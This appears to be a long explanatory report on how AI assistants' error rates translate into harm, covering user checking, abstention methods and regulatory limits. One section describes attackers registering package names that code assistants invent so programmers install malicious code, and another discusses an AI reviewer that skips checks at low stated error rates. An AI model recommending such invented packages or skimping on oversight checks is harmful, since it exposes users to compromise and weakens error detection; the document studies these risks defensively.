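Few readers will catch the errors themselves. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Clicking may not help if a source is missing or misleading.

### When rarer errors lead to less checking

Suppose that an assistant's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but its users come to trust it more and leave 50% of its answers unchecked instead of 20%. The share of answers that are both wrong and unchecked rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, so the more accurate assistant does more harm.

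| Error rate | Answers left unchecked | Wrong and unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% |

When the error rate halves, harm rises only if the share of answers left unchecked more than doubles. Complacency can also increase harm only so far, because the unchecked share can't exceed 100%. In this example, once the error rate is below 0.4%, users are better off than at the start even if they never check anything. The calculation assumes that every check succeeds and that the number of questions stays the same.

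A field experiment shows that such a reversal can happen. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI, who on average spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to simply accept the recommendation. Judging an applicant is different from checking a fact, though, because a recruiter can't look up the right answer.

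*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a more precise test, but the reviewer was an AI model checking another model's drafts. Its instructions put the cost of looking up a fact at three minutes and the cost of a missed error at ten hours. Nine lookups were enough to check a whole draft, so a full check was worthwhile if the stated error rate was above

(9 × 3) ÷ 600 = 4.5%

The model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews, and it switched from none to nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. Nine lookups caught every error. A reviewer like this would miss every error if 2% of drafts were wrong, but would miss none if 5% were wrong.

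On these figures, skipping the full check at a 2% error rate is reasonable, because the check takes 27 minutes and prevents an average loss of only 12 minutes. But the person who saves the time isn't always the one who suffers from the error. A clinic that stops checking drafts saves 27 minutes on each one while its patients bear the risk.

The reviewer also relied heavily on the error rate the researchers gave it. When 30% of the drafts were wrong but the researchers told it 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average. People who read that an assistant is wrong 3% of the time could also check too little. For example, the assistant might be wrong 30% of the time about rare diseases, and a patient with a rare disease would not know to check more often.

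People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies it in people who check images of white blood cells for rare immature ones. Reviewers who see the same low share of positive cases can develop the same bias, so a second reviewer may miss what the first one missed. Organisations can raise that share by mixing in more positive cases whose answers are already known. An operator could likewise plant wrong answers among those its staff check, provided somebody removes them before they reach users.

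*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI's errors become rarer. It adds that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

However, rarity may not be the only cause of complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes a 1993 flight-simulation experiment in which 40 people monitored an automated system that sometimes missed malfunctions. They were much worse at noticing its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high. The constant conditions included both low and high reliability, so steadiness itself seems to have made people less attentive.

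### How often people check, and which answers

Survey results vary widely on how often people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. Other surveys cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content and that 66% of employees trust a language model's output without checking it. The questions differed, and "at least some of the time" could include people who check only one answer in fifty.

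The harm formula depends on the share of wrong answers that people act on. None of these surveys measured that share, so the 1% figure in the dose calculation is still a guess.

Checking helps most when people check the answers that are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that participants with an ordinary assistant did not check wrong answers significantly more than correct ones. When the assistant showed its uncertainty about each answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. That is an improvement, but they still accepted or rejected almost half of the wrong answers without a search.

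Wrong answers are hard to pick out because they tend to be plausible. Cook notes in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* that a model might mistakenly name Chicago, but not Seattle, as the capital of Illinois. If developers remove the absurd errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice, and reliance will rise even if people are just as careful as before.

General warnings do little to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false answers. In one, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Describing where a system tends to fail looked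 more promising, but few researchers have tested this.

Better displays of an assistant's work can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of agents, assistants that carry out tasks on their own. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them surer of their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

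### Repeated errors: software packages and reputations

Programmers build software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people published under a name. Assistants that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Usually this does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which programmers who follow the recommendation then install.

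In 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code and found that about 20% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. They then ran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each. About 43% of the names appeared in all ten runs, and 39% did not appear again.

An attacker needs invented names that recur, so eliminating every name that appears only once would lower the error rate a lot but hardly hinder the attacker. Suppose that programmers ask an assistant for code a million times a day, and one invented name appears in 1 in 10,000 answers. Whoever registers that name can reach 100 programmers a day. Removing it might prevent many attacks while hardly changing the error rate. The harm can also grow while the model stays the same, because a wrong answer that was only a nuisance becomes a security breach once an attacker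 registers the name.

A repeated falsehood can also concentrate harm on one person. Suppose an assistant answers a billion questions a year, 200 of them about a particular teacher, and falsely describes the teacher as a convicted fraudster every time. These answers add only 1 in 5 million to the overall error rate, too little for an ordinary sample to detect, but one of the people asking may be a prospective employer. People have sued developers over false statements of this kind. A limit on the average error rate would not protect the teacher, but a way to report the error and have it corrected would.

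### Errors that build up over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. If any single error ruins the task and nobody corrects it, the chance of failure follows the same formula as the chance of a false claim in a long answer. The results for a task of 500 steps, with independent errors, are

| Error rate per step | Chance that the task fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 91.8% |
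| 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 0.005% | 2.5% |

When a task has many steps, halving a high error rate per step achieves little because most tasks still fail. Once errors are rare enough that few tasks contain one, halving the rate roughly halves the number of failed tasks. A developer could therefore reduce the error rate steadily for a long time before users noticed much difference.

Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes find their own mistakes, for example when a program doesn't run. They can also do worse if they reuse a wrong result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this contamination and distinguishes it from repeated exposure, where more steps bring more chances of an error. If an agent records a patient's weight incorrectly at the start, it may calculate every later dose correctly from the wrong number. Counting errors would then miss most of the damage, which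 depends on how early the mistake occurs and how often the agent reuses it. Park likewise argues in *AI Safety Under Uncertainty* that one invented assumption can spread through a whole workflow, but has no data on how often this happens.

Human intervention can limit how far errors compound. In a survey of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before somebody intervened. With an error rate of 1% per step, ten steps give a 9.6% chance of failure, and halving the rate reduces that to 4.9%, so harm is again nearly proportional to the error rate. Intervention takes people's time, and accuracy alone does not determine how much. The same paper cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

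### Rare but severe medical advice

An average error rate can hide the most harmful errors. Suppose a health assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers a year. In 990 it misstates something like the vitamin content of a vegetable, and in ten it tells someone with signs of a blood clot to wait a few days. Correcting the ten blood clot answers would prevent nearly all of the harm but reduce the error rate by only 1%, while correcting 500 of the vegetable answers would halve the error rate and prevent almost no harm.

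The formula can account for this if the operator applies it separately to each kind of error and adds up the results:

expected harm = volume × Σ (error rateₖ × relianceₖ × severityₖ)

where k stands for a kind of error. Aviation regulators do something similar when they set a much stricter limit for catastrophic failures than for minor ones. The difficulty is that the most severe errors may also be the rarest, so an operator would need a very large sample of ordinary questions to measure them. Testing many questions about chest pain or blood clots is more efficient.

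The blood-clot example is close to a real allegation. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lung. A lawsuit can show what kind of harm to look for, but not how common that harm is.

Severe errors can occur even when the assistant has the relevant knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people using their ordinary resources. Making the models perfect would have removed only a small part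 of that gap. A health assistant's developer might therefore prevent more harm by having it ask for missing symptoms and state its advice clearly than by reducing its error rate on written test cases.

### Careless speech

Many false answers do not injure any particular person. For example, someone learns the wrong date for a treaty, repeats it to a friend and never finds out it was wrong. A safety calculation that counts only serious injuries assigns each such error a severity of zero, so their total is zero however many occur.

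The Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell warned in 2024 about the harm from what they call careless speech, which is plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. They expect the harm to accumulate as small untruths degrade science, education and the shared facts that democratic debate depends on, and as people's knowledge becomes more uniform. They propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech.

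The harm, if it exists, probably depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. When an assistant gives different people different dates for a treaty, they may notice the disagreement and look it up. Nobody has a reason to check when it gives everyone the same wrong date and other companies' models share the mistake. The false date may then appear in essays and on websites, and later in the training text of new models. A consistent error could therefore do more diffuse harm than an equally frequent arbitrary one.

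One argument against counting careless speech as a harm is that it has no obvious baseline. Newspapers, teachers and search engines also make mistakes, and the chatbots in the NPR test repeated foreign propaganda less readily than search engines did. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time might still improve public knowledge if it replaces worse sources or answers questions people would otherwise never have looked up. This is a strong objection to treating every false answer as a loss, but it doesn't rule out harm from many people relying on a few similar models.

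Severity is also hard to measure. Nobody can trace a decline in shared knowledge to particular answers, so any figure would be a guess. A large figure would make almost any assistant intolerable, and a small one would change nothing. Careless speech also includes faults that an error rate misses. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories through failures of context and judgement. It takes more judgement to decide that an answer is misleading than that it is false, and some people would object to giving a regulator or a company that power.

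These difficulties are good reasons to leave careless speech out of a calculation of injuries per year, because an invented figure for its severity could outweigh everything researchers have measured. Developers could still publish how often their assistants make false statements of any kind and which ones they repeat most. Researchers could then look for the same falsehoods in schoolwork, scientific papers and news reports.

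## Holding an assistant to a chosen error rate

An operator whose assistant is wrong too often can wait for a better model or have the current one abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong. With abstention, the operator can aim for a chosen failure rate by setting a cutoff on the estimated chance of error, and the assistant answers only when the estimate is below that cutoff. This works only if the estimates are good.

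### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the cutoff into the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explains the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

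q × 1 − (1 − q) × 9 = 10q − 9

which is positive only if q is above 0.9. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average, while one with an 80% chance loses a whole point, so the model does better to abstain. The American SAT once deducted points for wrong answers too, and some Indian entrance exams have done the same.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this instruction to reform tests, which currently reward guessing, but an operator could also use it in a deployed assistant. The operator would set the penalty by judging how harmful a wrong answer is. A target of 0.9 suits a use in which one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good. The dose assistant's limit of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a target of 0.999 and a penalty of 999 points.

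The target caps the error rate only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 92% confidence are right 92% of the time. With a target of 0.9, each answer above the cutoff then has less than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the average chance of error across those answers is also below 10%. The table shows an invented example with this target and 1,000 questions.

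| Model's confidence | Questions | Wrong answers, well calibrated | Wrong answers, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| 92% | 200 | 16 | 100 |
| 60% | 200 | none (abstains) | none (abstains) |

The well-calibrated model gives 28 wrong answers out of 800, or 3.5%. The overconfident model is right only half the time when its confidence is 92%, so 14% of its answers are wrong even though its target error rate is the same.

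Many models have been badly overconfident. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in each answer. On SimpleQA, the quiz of obscure facts, GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 20 with reasoning on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 45. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% of the questions right, so it must have claimed near-certainty almost every time. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to check how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

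Models also need to act on the target. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote thresholds of 10, 50 or 90 into the prompts of two open-weight OpenAI models. Errors did not fall consistently as the threshold rose. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with randomly chosen targets, scoring it as Kalai and colleagues suggest, but it abstained about equally often whatever the target was.

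*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to a step in the training software. For each question, the software samples a group of answers, scores them and divides the scores by their spread. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty has the same effect as a 1-point penalty. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the scores at high targets so the largest penalties would not destabilise training.

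When the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. At the 0.9 target, 19% of its answers were therefore still wrong, although the target permits only 10%. A larger model's accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points with all the questions pooled, but by 37 points on a revised version of SimpleQA. The researchers trained the models on targets up to 0.9 and tested them up to 0.95, so the results provide little evidence about a target of 0.999.

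Another option is for the model to state its confidence and for ordinary software to apply the cutoff. Wu and colleagues trained a small model to state its confidence, using mathematics problems. On a mathematics competition, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 33 percentage points to 3. On SimpleQA, which its training had not covered, the gap shrank from 82 points to 46, which is still far too large for a safety limit. Operators should therefore test calibration on the subject where they need it, such as drug doses.

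### Cutoffs from a calibration set

Conformal methods do not require calibrated confidence. They need a score that tends to be higher for true claims than for false ones, and a set of questions whose answers people have checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used the following procedure with GPT-4:

1. The model answers n questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
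2. A program scores each claim, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same question support it.
3. People check every claim. For each question, the program finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims.
4. The program sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
5. When a new question arrives, the program deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff. If no claims are left, the assistant abstains.

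With 50 questions and a permitted error rate of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to the 41st cutoff. If a new question comes from the same mix as the other 50, its unknown lowest safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the order. The chance that the 41st cutoff is high enough is therefore at least 41 in 51, or just over 80%.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand. For biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. In one answer, about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the deletions removed his date of birth and award nominations but left his newspaper and books. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

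The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the method deletes more. Suppose a quarter of the assistant's answers contain a false claim that it repeats every time. Those claims get the highest possible score for agreement, so to keep the error rate below 20%, the program would have to set the cutoff above that score and delete everything. This loses the true claims too, but it keeps the error rate below the limit, which is possible only because people checked the calibration answers against the truth.

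With n checked answers, the guarantee cannot hold for a permitted error rate below 1 in n + 1, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 checked answers. With exactly 999, the program would have to use the highest of the 999 cutoffs, which might come from one unusual question.

The rule of three requires 3,000 error-free answers to support the same limit. The conformal method needs fewer because it limits only the average error rate across all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, not the rate for the one set the operator has. With 999 answers, the chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 1,000 is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%.

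The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose that 90% of questions are about common drugs, for which 5% of answers are wrong, and 10% are about rare drugs, for which 55% are wrong:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

The assistant meets its 10% limit exactly, but patients on rare drugs get wrong answers more often than right ones. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the error rate for any one topic or user can differ greatly from the target. An operator can calibrate a separate cutoff for rare drugs if it has enough checked answers about them.

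*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the cutoff vary with features of the prompt. In tests, the method came close to the target for both easy and hard questions, but it returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. It presumably offers less protection to groups that the chosen features do not distinguish.

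The calibration questions also have to resemble the questions users ask later. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examined assistants that look up documents before they answer. The guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration and test questions came from different sources and a small Llama model scored the claims. Some scoring methods had seemed robust with another model.

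Changing the assistant's settings can cause similar problems. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports results for models calibrated under one setting and run under another. With a target of 70%, the smallest model's success rate fell about 10 percentage points short in the worst mismatch, while two larger models stayed above the target or within a point of it. On average, a mismatch made the models more cautious than necessary. Each update therefore calls for a new calibration set or at least a check of the old cutoff.

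Some questions have no right answer, such as a question about the dose of a drug that does not exist. A score that detects these questions is useful, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that it does little to prevent wrong answers to ordinary questions. No cutoff on such a score could certify a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any model tested. The paper proposes using two scores, each with its own cutoff and error budget.

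### A risk budget for each prompt

An average over questions offers little comfort to someone who asks one of the difficult ones. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets a risk budget ε for each prompt instead. The budget is the largest tolerable share of invalid answers if the assistant responded to that same prompt many times. A program enforces it as follows:

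1. Sample an answer, and have an automatic verifier mark it valid or invalid.
2. Calculate the share of invalid answers so far, R, and a margin of error, r.
3. If R + r is at most ε, accept the prompt. Sample one more answer and send it to the user.
4. If R − r is above ε, reject the prompt and abstain.
5. Otherwise, return to step 1. Abstain if 40 answers have not settled the matter.

The margin after n answers is

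r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) ÷ δ) ÷ 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance of a mistaken decision, set at 5%. This margin is wide enough that the program can check the results after every answer without overstating how safe the assistant is.

Mohandas tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B with a risk budget of 40%. The program accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no invalid answers among those the program returned.

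A budget of 40% is far too loose for most uses, and stricter budgets quickly become expensive. Even if every sampled answer is valid, the formula gives these minimums:

| Risk budget for one prompt | Answers to sample |
|---|---|
| 40% | 17 |
| 26.3% | 40 |
| 10% | 296 |
| 1% | about 32,300 |

A formula designed for rare errors would require fewer answers, but even the rule of three requires 300 for each new question when the tolerated error rate is 1%. The reported results also do not fit the published formula, which requires at least 17 answers, because the program reportedly accepted easy questions after an average of 9.3. The experiment may have used a narrower margin than the published one, so it is weak evidence that the guarantee holds in practice.

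The verifier is a bigger problem. Suppose an assistant always wrongly says that patients can take ainovirine with or without food. If the verifier is a language model that learned the same misconception, or if it only checks whether the answers agree, it will mark all 40 answers valid. The program will certify a falsehood with an apparent error rate of zero. Detecting errors that recur on every attempt requires checking the answers against an outside source of truth.

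A verifier with access to the official drug instructions would catch this error, but an operator who had one could run it on the one answer the user is about to receive. Mohandas's program sends the user a newly generated answer, and the procedure does not require anyone to check it.

### What abstention costs

Researchers plot error against coverage, here the share of questions the assistant answers, to show how much coverage is lost by lowering the error rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives an example from 300 questions about videos. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two.

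| Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 23.6% | 75.4% | 23.3% |
| 63.7% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 6.0% |
| 17.3% | 1.9% | 17.0% | 0.3% |

Moving from the first row to the second loses about one right answer for each wrong answer avoided, and moving from the second to the third loses about seven. The first move is worthwhile if an error does more harm than a right answer does good, and the second only if the harm is at least seven times the good. The last row is also uncertain, because 17.3% of 300 is only 52 answers, one of which was wrong. The true error rate at that cutoff could easily be several times higher than the measured rate.

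The tradeoff between error rate and coverage differs across systems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that abstention often halved the error rate on scientific claims and biomedical questions. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a framework for research groups that cut the error rate among answers from 52% to 10%, while coverage fell from 84% to 63%. Some of that improvement may come from better answers rather than abstention.

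The gains can also be small. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 59% of a set of short factual questions right when it answered all of them. When it questioned itself before answering, with a cutoff of 0.90, it answered 85% to 88% of the questions, depending on the version of the method, and got 65% to 66% of those right. A cutoff of 0.90 therefore does not guarantee 90% accuracy.

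With a better score, an assistant can meet the same error limit while withholding fewer right answers. If the score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the assistant would not have to withhold any right answers. If the score were no better than chance, abstention would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the error rate among the remaining answers would not change. An operator can therefore compare scoring methods by counting the right answers withheld under each to reach the same limit.

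These curves don't show what happens to people whose questions go unanswered. A patient who asks the assistant about a dose and gets no answer may guess, or may phone a pharmacist, which is slower but probably safer. If many patients guess, a stricter cutoff could increase harm even as the assistant's measured error rate falls. Sending the unanswered questions to a pharmacist would avoid this, but at a coverage of 63.7% and a million questions a year, the pharmacist would receive about 1,000 questions a day.

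### Are some errors inevitable?

Several mathematical results seem to suggest that no setting can keep errors under control. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first proved that calibrated models have a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

In this theorem, unlike for confidence targets, "calibrated" means roughly that the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs. Later training can move a model away from this kind of calibration, for instance by teaching it to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for models that have just finished the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, though it would be a poor general-purpose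 assistant.

Xu and colleagues' 2024 theorem covers every language model that a computer can run, however its developers trained it. Suzuki's *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* restates the proof. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model on the list is likewise wrong infinitely often.

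The theorem assumes a truth constructed to defeat every model, and it does not account for how often people ask the questions a model gets wrong. Suzuki points out that an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first ten right and the rest wrong makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate in use is only 1 in 1,024.

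Suzuki and three co-authors prove that, with enough training data, the error rate can be made as low as anyone likes. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions with their correct answers and returns nothing for any other question. As the program memorises more examples, the chance that a user asks a question it hasn't memorised approaches zero.

This proof has demanding assumptions too. All the training answers must be correct, and the training questions must come from the same mix as users' questions. The amount of data required can also be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki acknowledges that such figures are too pessimistic for real language, which has patterns a model can learn, but the proof does not establish how much data a practical assistant would need.

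A numeric target is compatible with the mathematics on both sides. Xu and colleagues rule out an error rate of zero over all possible questions, but a tolerable failure rate is a small positive number for the questions people actually ask. Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate applies to a model that has not learned to abstain. Suzuki's result shows that any positive target is achievable in principle, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular assistant can meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and still answer most of its users' questions.

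## Numeric limits in current standards, pilots and insurance

Few regulators have set a numeric limit on how often an assistant may be wrong. China comes closest with the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The standard is mainly for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Compliance is formally voluntary, but the standard supports the registration of such services with the authorities. The Georgetown University centre that translated it considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

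### How a service can get facts wrong and still pass in China

Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
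| Inaccurate or unhelpful content | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider can divide the other 870 questions among the risks as it likes. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand. They also run an automatic check on at least 1,000 questions, and the model has to reach 90% on both checks.

The last group covers answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and answers that are not grossly wrong but can't help the user. If the bank has 40 questions on these two risks, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. A model that fails all 20 loses 2 percentage points and can still pass if it fails 80 other questions. Even if the sample happened to include all 40 and the model failed every one, it would lose only 4 points.

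Some false answers could count under other risks. An invented fraud conviction would be defamation, a wrong dose might count as endangering someone's health, and the first group includes "false and harmful information". At the minimum question counts, these three risks add 90 questions to the bank. A model that failed every question on all five risks would fail about 65 of the 1,000 and still pass, with a score of 93.5%.

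The standard associates inaccurate and unhelpful content with sensitive services such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. It also requires these services to have protective measures that match the level of risk, but sets no error rate for them. For accuracy in general, it requires technical measures that reduce errors. Assessors check the provider's documents to see whether it has these measures, but don't check how well they work.

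Limits on training data don't fill this gap. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but that term mainly covers the first four groups of risks. A website full of outdated drug doses could therefore stay in the training data unless someone judged that it endangered health.

The 90% limit applies to the model's output before any filtering. In a system with several layers of protection, it covers only one component, and a provider may well block many of the bad outputs before users see them. But the standard has no corresponding limit for the answers that reach users.

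Another pair of limits concerns refusals. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, geography and health. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. If testers count "I don't know" as a refusal, a model may abstain on only 15 of 300 questions it should answer. The model in He et al. abstained on about 49% of questions at a confidence target of 0.9. A provider whose model is often unsure might do better to let it guess, since a wrong answer about geography is unlikely to count against the 90% requirement.

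The 90% limit is loose enough that 1,000 questions can test it reasonably well. A model that produces risky content 11% of the time would pass about one check in six by luck. Providers must also update the questions at least monthly and repeat the assessment after important model updates, which partly addresses the problem of outdated test results.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and state institutes. The drafters did not derive the 90% figure from a tolerable amount of harm. The same percentage applies to incitement to terrorism, age discrimination and bad science, whereas aviation regulators set a separate limit for each level of severity.

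### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no numeric limit on error rates. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 9 similarly requires the residual risk to be acceptable. An assistant does not count as high-risk merely because people can ask it medical questions. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice.

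Leaving out the number makes sense for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, because their errors cause very different kinds of harm. A declared accuracy also gives buyers something to hold the provider to, but the provider has considerable freedom to choose the metric. A provider could declare OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims or as 5.8% of answers, and a buyer who saw only the first might think the model much safer.

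Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise, and in 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one reason the law was postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, a standard for so many uses is more likely to specify how providers should measure accuracy than to set one minimum for all of them.

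### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's limits apply to single products with narrow tasks. The state can suspend a rule for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, so that a company can try something the rule forbids. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026 and that AI could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctors check every prescription at first, and the checks become lighter if the results are good.

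| Company | What its AI may do | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs | No number in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric prescriptions | Above 98% for 250 requests, then above 99% for 1,000 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

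Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, doctors review prescription renewals before they are sent to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review them afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set results it has to achieve.

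The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This is sensible because 250 good decisions about allergy tablets are weak evidence that decisions about blood thinners will also be good. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including the heart drug flecainide.

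In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and there were no "clinical hallucinations". By the rule of three, no hallucinations in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Urgent-care consultations are also a different task from renewing prescriptions.

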